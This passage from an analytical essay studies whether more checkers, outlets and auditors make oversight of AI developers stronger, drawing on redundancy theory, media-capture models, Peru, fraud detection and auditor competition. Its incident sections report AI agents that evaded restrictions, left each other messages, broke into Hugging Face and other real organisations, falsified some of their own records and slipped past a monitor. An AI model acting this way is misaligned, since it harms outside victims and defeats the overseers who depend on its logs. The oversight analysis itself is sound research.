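At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. For AI, it might be a checker that leaks what it was given to inspect. Norvane could let six outside groups examine its agent's full code and parameters, but each group would be another place a thief could steal them from. That is a reason to limit how many groups get the most sensitive access, or to have them all work on Norvane's premises, but not to limit how many test the agent from outside.

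Sagan's second mechanism is shirking. People who know that others are on watch may take less care themselves, whereas an aircraft engine does not know that there is another engine. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Putting these numbers into the detection formula gives the following results:

| Guards | Effectiveness of each | Effectiveness of the group |
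|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Bunn replies that this collapse comes from subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard. If each added guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the group's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a reduction of 5%, it quickly approaches 100% and stays there. Extra guards may even make each other braver. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expects they would be more likely to fight if they thought they could win. Similarly, a small research group might find it easier to criticise a large developer if other groups were likely to support it.

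No public data showed which curve is right for guards, and Bunn recommended measuring it in mock attacks. If the milder 15% reduction applied to AI checkers that start with a 20% chance of detection, three would find 37% of faults and six would find 43%. Adding a seventh would slightly lower the share found. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short paper that uses an economic model, also finds that free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable.

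Free-riding is probably weaker among organisations that compete to publish first, since a newspaper gains little from a story that a rival has already printed. It is a greater danger among official bodies, because each can assume that another has done the tedious tests. The shortage of skilled staff is another constraint. If only thirty people in the world can test a repair agent properly, six groups of five may find fewer problems than two groups of fifteen.

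The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they trust the backup. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Its booster joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings. Managers at the company that made the booster first wanted to delay the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second seal, which the cold also affected. There are other explanations, including pressure to launch on time. In the Norvane case, the electricity company that let its repair planners go made a similar mistake if it relied on outside testers to catch any problem with the agent.

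*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates all three mechanisms in a simple security system. Common-mode errors caused extra guards to reduce security. Shirking wasted much of the added effort and made common-mode errors worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause extra guards to reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. The simulation builds in Sagan's assumptions, so it shows how the mechanisms could interact but does not measure how strong they are in real organisations.

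### Shared blind spots

Checkers can all work hard and still miss the same faults. Suppose that half of all faults are invisible to every checker, perhaps because they all use the same simulated grid, and that each checker independently finds 40% of the rest. One checker then finds 20% of all faults, and six together find 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^6), or 48%. If each checker instead had an independent 20% chance of finding any fault, six would find 74%.

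| Checkers | Faults found if blind spots are unrelated | Faults found if half are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 6 | 74% | 48% |
| 12 | 93% | 49.9% |

However many similar checkers there are, they can find at most half the faults. A seventh would add about one percentage point. But if a checker used real alarm logs and found just 20% of the faults that the others cannot find, it would add ten points, even if it found nothing else. A different method or kind of access can therefore improve detection much more than another organisation can.

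Researchers can detect the overlap only by comparing which faults each checker finds, because every checker has a 20% success rate in both columns. They have begun to make this kind of comparison with the mistakes of AI models from different companies.

Similarity among checkers also helps refusal but hinders detection. Six developers with the same training and rules may all refuse the minister, as an effective refusal requires. If they also test one another's agents, their similarity may leave half of the faults undiscovered.

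### Paying everyone to keep quiet

A check fails if the checker finds a fault but accepts money to hide it. Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat built the standard economic model of this problem for the news media in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2005). In the model, an incumbent politician faces re-election, and voters cannot tell before they vote whether the incumbent is good or bad. If the incumbent is bad, the media may obtain proof of it. They cannot invent proof, so the incumbent only needs to stop them from publishing what they have.

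The model uses these symbols:

- n is the number of news outlets, all of which hold the same evidence.
- a is the most that an outlet can earn from its audience by publishing the story. If several outlets publish, they share this amount equally.
- r is what the incumbent gains from re-election. It is unrelated to the refusal rate in the earlier formula.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the cost of passing a benefit to an outlet. A payment that costs the incumbent t is worth t/τ to the outlet, so with τ = 2 half of it is lost on the way.

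The incumbent makes each outlet a private offer. Each outlet either accepts and stays silent or rejects the offer and publishes. A single published report is enough to inform all voters, who then decide.

Because one report informs everybody, the incumbent would waste money by silencing all but one outlet. It therefore pays either every outlet or none. An outlet that receives an offer can infer that all the others will accept theirs. If it rejects its own, it will be the only one with the story and will earn the full a rather than a/n. It accepts only if t/τ is at least a, so the incumbent must pay it at least τa.

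Silencing all n outlets then costs nτa. This is worthwhile if nτa is less than r, or in other words if

n < r/(τa).

The media stay free if n is at or above this threshold. Suppose that r = 10, a = 1 and τ = 2. Each outlet costs 2 to silence, so the incumbent can silence four for 8 and still profit. Silencing five would cost 10, the whole gain, so it takes five outlets to keep the media free. If τ falls to 1, each outlet costs 1. The incumbent can then profitably silence nine, so it takes ten to keep the media free.

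If each outlet accepted compensation for only its share of the lost audience, a/n, the total would be n × τ × a/n = τa. With τ = 2, silence would cost 2a however many outlets there were. Having more outlets protects the media in this model only because each one knows it can break the silence alone.

All the outlets in the model have the same evidence, so extra ones discover nothing new, but they still make a cover-up more expensive. More checkers can therefore help even when they all have the same blind spots, though only with faults they can see. The benefit also arrives suddenly. In the first example, going from one outlet to four changes nothing for voters, but adding a fifth frees all the outlets.

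Doubling τ, the difficulty of paying outlets, has the same effect in the formula as doubling n, the number of outlets. Besley and Prat expect τ to be low for state-owned media and for outlets that belong to larger business groups, whose owners a government can reward through their other businesses. Until 2003, for example, the group that owned the carmaker FIAT controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers and could benefit from limits on Asian car imports. Outlets with many small shareholders should be the hardest to influence.

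Several extensions of the model make the number of outlets less reassuring. If outlets can choose whether to enter the market, a captured industry may contain more of them than a free one, because honest outlets have to share the audience, while each captured outlet is paid as much for its silence as a monopoly on the story would be worth.

In another extension, each outlet decides how much to spend on investigation, and those that spend most learn of scandals that others miss. The incumbent can afford to silence a certain number of informed outlets. With r = 10, a = 1 and τ = 2, that number is five, so a scandal comes out only if at least six outlets know about it. Voters therefore learn only of scandals that the sixth-best investigator finds. If finding a share s of scandals costs an outlet s², the top five, which the incumbent pays to stay silent, each find half of all scandals, but the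 sixth finds only about 8%.

Loyal audiences weaken the protection further. If only half of the audience would switch to another outlet for the story, an outlet that publishes alone gains fewer readers, so its silence is cheaper to buy. Keeping the media free in the same example then takes nine outlets rather than five. Prat's essay *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, imagines two television channels with equal audiences. One channel's viewers also follow other news sources, while the other channel is the only source for half the country. The second channel is much more dangerous if captured, but a count of outlets or a ranking by audience would treat the two alike.

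Besley and Prat compared 88 countries, and the results fit the model. Where the five largest newspapers held more than 75% of the market, heads of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher, at 3.5 against 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. But the comparison cannot show that concentration was the cause, because a long-serving ruler might have closed newspapers, or poverty might have led to both few newspapers and corrupt government.

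### What silence cost in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori of Peru in the 1990s, kept receipts, videotapes and signed contracts for the bribes he paid. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare the bribes paid to different checks on the government between 1998 and 2000.

| Who received bribes | Typical individual bribe per month | Total per month |
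|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, partly a guess |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest recipients of cash | More than $3 million |

McMillan and Zoido explain much of the gap with the logic of Besley and Prat's model. Congress had 120 members and Fujimori's party won 51 seats in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides and five others to act as informants. He had 69 opposition members to choose from, so none could demand much. Similarly, he needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges to win a case. But any one widely watched television channel could have told the country what was happening, so he had to bribe all such channels. Adding members to a body that decides by majority gives much less protection than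 adding organisations that can each act alone.

The price gap may have other causes. Channel owners were richer than judges, and a few thousand dollars a month might not have interested them. Television also reached most of Peru's 28 million people and let viewers know that others had seen the same report, which made it easier for them to protest together. The records support the idea that each channel could hold out for more, but they cannot show how much of the price was due to this.

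Montesinos did not bribe Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. The newspaper *El Comercio*, which owned the channel, also remained independent. Montesinos dismissed the paper's print run of 80,000 as too small to worry about, although its owners may have valued their reputation too highly to take a bribe anyway.

In September 2000, an opposition politician obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides, and played it at a press conference. Channel N showed it repeatedly. Montesinos threatened the owners of the other channels, but they began to show the tape too, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. The government soon collapsed. Channel N had too few viewers to inform the country by itself, but its broadcasts meant that the channels Montesinos had bought had much less to gain by staying silent.

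A government can also use force. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said that he had refused $19 million for a veto over the channel's news. After the channel broadcast critical reports in 1997, the government removed his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, and a compliant judge gave control to other shareholders. The takeover led to protests in Lima and criticism abroad, so using force had drawbacks too. It worked because the courts had already lost their independence, which suggests that the value of one type of checker depends partly on the others.

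### When more outlets become cheaper to silence

*The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) changes two of Besley and Prat's assumptions and finds that extra outlets can make it easier for a politician to capture the media. In their model, only a fraction α of voters looks for political news. The others read one outlet for sport or gossip and learn about a scandal only if that outlet publishes it. If α is below one half, the politician can leave some outlets free and still keep half of the voters uninformed, which is enough to win.

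Competition also splits the readers into smaller groups, so each outlet has less money to lose by staying silent and costs less to pay off, though there are more outlets to pay. An outlet with readership x earns x^δ, and when δ is greater than 1, large outlets earn more per reader than small ones.

Suppose that α = 0.4 and δ = 2. The total cost of capture then depends on the number of outlets as follows:

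| Outlets | Outlets that must be silent | Total cost of capture | Result if re-election is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | Captured |
| 3 | 3 | 0.96 | Captured |
| 4 | 4 | 1.12 | Free |
| 5 | 5 | 1.28 | Free |
| 6 | 5 | 0.40 | Captured |

With up to five outlets, the politician has to silence them all, and the total cost rises with each one added, as Besley and Prat would expect. With six, the politician can leave one free. That outlet informs the 40% of voters who look for political news and a sixth of the other 60%, which is exactly half of all voters, and the incumbent wins ties in the model. The other five also become cheaper to silence, because any of them that broke the story would have to share its readers with the free outlet. The total cost falls by more than two thirds, and it approaches zero as the number of outlets grows without limit.

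Both changes are necessary for this result. If at least half of voters look for political news, the politician again has to silence every outlet. If earnings rise only in proportion to readership, the cost of capture does not fall to zero as the number of outlets grows.

Trombetta and Rossignoli cite evidence for each step. In one study they mention, a new newspaper reduced existing papers' circulation by nearly 20% and revenue by about 40%. In Bulgaria, most traditional media lost money, relied on advertising from public institutions, and gave the government favourable coverage. But there is little direct evidence on how competition affects capture. A review they cite finds that competition generally helps, but this finding rests mostly on indirect tests.

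Peru partly fits both models. Montesinos acted as Trombetta and Rossignoli would predict, buying the outlets with large audiences and leaving the small ones alone. He lost power because the other outlets spread a small outlet's report. This is closer to Besley and Prat's assumption that one report informs everybody.

### Which assumptions fit AI checkers

In Besley and Prat's model, every outlet has the evidence and would profit from publishing it. Few AI checkers meet both conditions. Suppose that six organisations know about Norvane's missing alarms: a university group, a newspaper, an energy ministry, a rival developer whose own agent has the same flaw, a cloud company that owns shares in Norvane, and an auditor that Norvane pays. The last three would lose by speaking up, so Norvane only has to pay the first three to stay silent. If silence is worth 10 to Norvane, and the other values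 are a = 1 and τ = 2, Norvane would have to pay six willing publishers 12, more than their silence is worth, but it can silence three for 6.

The cost of passing on benefits, τ, may also be lower in AI than in the press. A politician who bribes a newspaper risks prison, but a developer can legally offer a research grant, a consulting contract or cheap use of its models. If the developer also benefits from such a deal, the deal costs it less than it is worth to the checker. With τ = 0.5, it would take twenty checkers to keep them free in this example. Rules that stop developers from choosing or paying their own auditors would raise τ, and might do more to keep checkers free than adding several under the current rules.

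Besley and Prat also consider a politician who rewards outlets with access, such as an exclusive interview, instead of money. An interview loses value as more outlets receive one, so having many outlets still protects the media. Access to an AI model is different because an evaluator can't work without it, and it may be almost as valuable when ten others have it too. A developer could then keep many evaluators quiet by threatening to cut each of them off. A legal right to access would remove this threat, however many evaluators there are.

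The assumption that evidence is verifiable fits some faults well. If the university group publishes its 200 planted faults and anyone can buy the agent, other groups can repeat the test, and Norvane would have to silence all of them. The assumption fits less well when the proof is in confidential logs, because Norvane can dispute what the logs mean and needs to silence only the few people who have seen them.

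Whether one report is enough depends on who needs to hear it. Norvane's customers are a few hundred electricity companies that follow news about their suppliers closely, so a single credible report could reach nearly all of them, as in Besley and Prat's model. A chatbot with a billion users is closer to the case Trombetta and Rossignoli describe. Most users don't look for news about AI testing, so a developer could tolerate a critical report in a small outlet as long as the larger ones ignored it. A dozen poorly funded evaluators might therefore be cheaper to silence than four with secure incomes and a wide audience.

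## Who discovers faults in AI systems and in companies?

The examples so far assumed that several organisations already knew about Norvane's missing alarms. But someone has to find a fault first, and often that person was not hired to look for it. The best evidence on who finds faults comes from corporate fraud, where researchers can trace each case back to whoever exposed it.

### Who exposed corporate frauds

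Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues gives the following shares:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Regulators of a particular industry | 16% |
| News media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets | 6% |
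| Everyone else | 31% |

In the published version, employees, industry regulators and the media together account for 43% of cases rather than 49%, which is still a large share. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of cases before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

Dyck and colleagues attribute the pattern to incentives and access to information. An employee may see a false invoice that never reaches an investor. Monetary rewards for exposing frauds against the government also affected who came forward, without bringing more frivolous lawsuits.

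These shares cover only the frauds that came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same three economists, uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate how many stayed hidden. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who examined their accounts with unusual suspicion, as did investors and journalists. In an invented example, this scrutiny exposes fraud at 6% of former Andersen clients, while ordinary checks expose it at 2% of other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, ordinary checks catch at most a third of frauds, and fewer if the closer scrutiny also missed some.

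The economists also estimated one third from the real data. They estimated that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. The economists found no sign that they were, though it is easy to suspect after Enron.

### How outsiders found Volkswagen's emissions

The US Environmental Protection Agency certified Volkswagen's diesel cars as meeting its limits on nitrogen oxides, but some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* (Zycher, 2017) describes how this was discovered. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. By about May 2014, the team had found that some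 vehicles far exceeded the US standard.

The EPA, an agency with legal powers, then ran its own tests. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall could fix it, but the EPA found that the cars' software recognised an official test and fully turned on the emission controls only during that test. Zycher points out that cars without such software can also pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, so the discrepancy the university found could not by itself prove cheating.

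Any number of laboratories repeating the official test would have passed these cars. The university team found the fault because it used a different method. For the same reason, a checker with real alarm logs would add more than a seventh checker using the usual simulated grid.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, two frontier developers each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They used the same interface as paying customers, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August.

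Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help simulated users with harmful requests, but that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved at least as well as the Claude models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were also somewhat easier than o3 to trick into breaking their rules.

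The findings were useful, and each developer published some that were favourable to its competitor. But neither developer saw the other's unreleased models or internal records. A university with the same access and tests could have found the same faults. Both companies also had to consent to the exercise, so it provides little evidence of what a rival would discover if a developer had something to hide.

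### Who noticed what in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, about two months after they began getting around restrictions inside OpenAI. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI, in late May |
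| 27 June | Agents caused suspicious traffic in OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool; on-call staff traced the traffic to a test and let the test continue |
| 4 to 5 July | Agents' activity made an internal service crash | OpenAI's security responders, who cut off the agents' access; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which published a notice on 16 July |
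| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents went further into OpenAI's own systems | An OpenAI monitoring tool |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day |

OpenAI had better access than anyone else, and its staff saw part of the problem 55 days before the company connected its agents to the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. The company needed a better link between the staff who had seen the warning signs and those who could stop the tests.

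Hugging Face used AI models to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. It could see its own systems and had an obvious reason to protect them, but it had no access to OpenAI's records and could not tell whose model was responsible. That became clear only when OpenAI found stolen login details in its own investigation and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

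The investigation of this fault at the frontier also depended on having a choice of AI suppliers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a developer some way behind the frontier. Hugging Face could run this model on its own computers, and it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

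The public had to piece together who had found what. In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face's post. OpenAI's August report supports the sources' order of events, since its alert came three days after Hugging Face's notice. But the agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered that alert, so OpenAI would probably have discovered the intrusion eventually without Hugging Face.

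### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

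Several organisations could have noticed sooner. Anthropic held the records, and Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environment. A misunderstanding between the two had left that environment connected to the internet. The three organisations whose systems Claude entered could have detected the intrusions, but the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not. A victim has an incentive to look, but may not have Hugging Face's skill.

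Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The prospect of outside scrutiny therefore helped uncover the incident before METR began investigating. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly described their targets as simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring tools would also have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's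 written reasoning would have led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk.

### What governments, evaluators and academics have found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its results. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

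Cyber Daily reports that the institute opened an investigation within an hour of noticing the problem. The institute could compare two developers' models on the same task without one competitor having to inspect another. But it had deliberately given the models internet access with some safeguards off, so the test that revealed the fault also exposed outsiders to it. Sagan's warning that an extra guard can cause the harm it is meant to prevent also applies to AI testers.

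METR has seen more of the developers' internal work than most outsiders. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge, at least on a small scale. The assessment period ended in March, two months before OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages. OpenAI still had to notice that case itself, although METR had identified the general danger.

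After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had falsified some entries, always on a small scale, so anyone relying on an agent's own records could be misled.

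OpenAI chose the investigation's dates and its seven questions, and excluded the later attack on its own systems and its handling of the incident. It could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its editing decisions.

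OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information.

Academics with much less access have found important faults. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues, several of them at Carnegie Mellon University, used open-weight models to develop text that bypassed the models' safety training. The same text often worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, whose inner workings the researchers could not see.

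### What each checker can see

The table below summarises the usual position, though individual agreements differ.

| Checker | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Competitors' released models and its own records | Competitors' internal models and records |
| Invited evaluator or auditor | Some internal models, records and staff | Anything the developer excludes |
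| Government institute | Released models, some unreleased ones and its own test results | Most of what agents do inside a developer |
| Academic group | Released models and the parameters of open-weight ones | Internal models and records |
| Employee | Internal models and decisions close to their own work | What other teams have noticed |
| Journalist | Public documents and whatever sources reveal | Anything that nobody discloses |
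| Affected company | Damage to its own systems | Which developer's model caused it |

Employees are better placed to see faults than any other group that might speak publicly, but most of their recent warnings concern the pace of development rather than a particular fault. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher named Marks, who said that more senior employees were more concerned. Such statements can alert the public, but outsiders cannot test them the way the EPA tested the university's finding about Volkswagen. Journalists have the same difficulty with a tip unless the source also provides documents.

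### Models that never leave the company

The West Virginia researchers could measure Volkswagen's cars because the cars were on sale, but a growing share of the most important AI systems are not on sale. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the Hugging Face attack, and another such model caused one of Anthropic's incidents.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic staff used heavily for coding and generating data, but that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic found it noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the gain was smaller than the earlier one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Such delays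 prolong the period when only staff and invited testers can examine a model.

Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from some misuse, but it also shuts out most of the people who might find the model's faults. Customers cannot report strange behaviour, academics cannot repeat a test, and rivals cannot buy access. Having six frontier developers instead of two does not improve scrutiny of the model if the others cannot use it. Finding faults then depends on the developer's own staff, the few outsiders it admits, and any company that the model happens to harm. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, which would help if it covers internal models and the records of how staff use them.

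### Would losing one developer matter?

If OpenAI or Anthropic left the market, other organisations could probably do most of the inspection it does of competitors' models. METR, the UK institute and universities can all test released models, and METR has seen internal ones that rivals have not. Apart from the 2025 exercise, none of the AI faults described here was found by one frontier developer inspecting another's model. METR or Hugging Face's security team might be harder to replace.

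A second developer gave Anthropic a reason to search its records. If the two companies had merged, the combined company might still have searched all its records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found the same incidents. But it would have decided alone how much to publish, and nobody could have compared its account with a competitor's. That would have been a real loss, though another developer running similar tests could make up for much of it as long as several remained.

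The loss would be much greater if only one developer were left. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, had previously worked at OpenAI. A researcher who fell out with a sole developer would have no other frontier employer to go to, and so would have more reason to keep quiet. Similarly, if one of the four companies in METR's trial assessment denied it access, METR could still study internal models at the other three, but a sole developer could end that work by refusing access.

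## Do more competing auditors produce stricter audits?

A developer that can deny an evaluator access can also choose a more lenient one. Most companies that need an audit, a credit rating or a vehicle inspection choose and pay the firm that does the work, even though the report is meant to protect others, such as investors or people who breathe the exhaust. The auditor's customer wants a favourable result, and the people who want an accurate one are usually not customers. Since competition normally pushes sellers to give customers what they want, it may make auditors more lenient.

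### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose a new law requires Norvane to commission a yearly audit of its repair agent. An auditor finds the missing alarms and has to decide whether to report them. Its choice depends on four numbers:

- V is the value of future work from Norvane, say $10 million.
- q is the probability that Norvane replaces the auditor after a bad report.
- d is the probability that somebody else later exposes the fault if the auditor hides it, say 10%.
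- L is what that exposure would cost the auditor in fines and lost clients, say $30 million.

On average, reporting the fault costs the auditor qV and hiding it costs dL, so the auditor is better off reporting only if qV is less than dL. Here, hiding the fault costs $3 million. If Norvane has only one other auditor to turn to, and that firm may be busy or just as strict, q might be 20%. Reporting then costs $2 million, so the auditor reports the fault. If five other firms want the work, q might be 60%. Reporting then costs $6 million, and the auditor does better by hiding the fault.

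Competition can also raise L. If electricity companies avoid auditors with poor records because better ones are available, exposure might cost the auditor $70 million. Hiding the fault would then cost $7 million, and honesty would again be more profitable. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) calls these two forces "catering" and "reputation". Theory alone cannot show which is stronger.

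Norvane might also commission several audits and publish only the most favourable. Suppose each auditor independently has a 50% chance of finding the fault. Norvane then has a 50% chance of a clean report with one auditor, and a 94% chance of at least one clean report with four. But if Norvane must publish all four reports, there is a 94% chance that at least one reveals the fault. The effect of adding auditors therefore depends on who controls publication.

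### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, and they earn most of their income from the borrowers they grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business for decades. Regulators repeatedly called for more competition, and competition increased as a third agency, Fitch, grew.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's market share to study how the two older agencies responded to competition. As Fitch grew, the older agencies gave companies higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded on those companies' bonds, and worse at predicting which companies would default. Companies becoming safer could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings predicted default less well.

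The effect on rating levels was small. Vu and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation rise in Fitch's share went with an increase of 0.19 notches in S&P's average rating (one notch is a single step on the scale, such as from A to A+). They also note that the result is disputed. Using similar data, Bae and colleagues found in 2015 that the effect disappeared once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries and excluded regulated firms. But in 2019, Bae and colleagues found the original pattern in Canada, where a smaller agency, DBRS, gave more favourable and less informative ratings as S&P's share grew.

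### Twenty-eight million emissions tests

Vehicle testing offers far more data. New York State requires emissions tests and licenses private garages to carry them out. A driver whose car fails may take future servicing and repairs elsewhere, and this business can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Where the state fixes the price of a test, garages can still compete for drivers by making the test easier to pass.

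Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28,001,355 vehicle tests at 11,423 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor mattered less than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. Competition mainly reduced the number of unusually strict garages.

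Garages were not assigned to neighbourhoods at random, so areas with many garages might simply have had cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues tested this using a rule change. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could cheat by temporarily adjusting the car or testing a different one. From 2004, newer cars had a test that read the car's computer. Competition increased leniency much more for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and cleaner cars would not explain that difference.

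New garages facing competition were more lenient than established ones, probably because they had few regular customers and a high risk of going out of business. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. Many AI evaluators are also new, so a rule that only encouraged more of them to enter the market might attract firms with the strongest reason to please developers.

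### When competition makes raters stricter

The effect of competition on credit ratings can depend on which rival is growing. Vu and colleagues studied ratings of 132 countries' government debt between 2000 and 2016. A one-standard-deviation rise in Fitch's regional share was associated with ratings that were 1.6 notches higher at Moody's and one notch higher at S&P. The effect was stronger where governments paid for the rating. But as DBRS grew, the three larger agencies became stricter.

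DBRS was lenient, with ratings averaging 0.3 notches higher than the other agencies'. Vu and colleagues think the larger agencies tightened their standards to protect their reputations and make the newcomer look less credible. Stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate, but this is evidence that competition does not always lower standards. Their review also mentions that S&P invested in better ratings to win business in the insurance market, and that in a laboratory experiment competition reduced the incentive to inflate ratings, partly because each rating earned a lower fee.

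The link between competition and higher ratings weakened after Europe and the United States tightened supervision of the rating agencies from 2010. In the Norvane example's terms, supervision probably raised d and L, so that agencies feared getting caught more than losing a client.

When a rule accepts a favourable verdict from any one auditor, the most lenient auditor sets the standard, however many strict ones there are. At one point, DBRS was the only one of the agencies that still rated Portugal's debt as investment grade, and its rating allowed banks to keep using Portuguese bonds as collateral at the European Central Bank.

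### Changing the rules in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

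The economists worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half the factories kept the usual system. For the others, the experiment made three changes at once:

- The experiment assigned auditors to factories at random.
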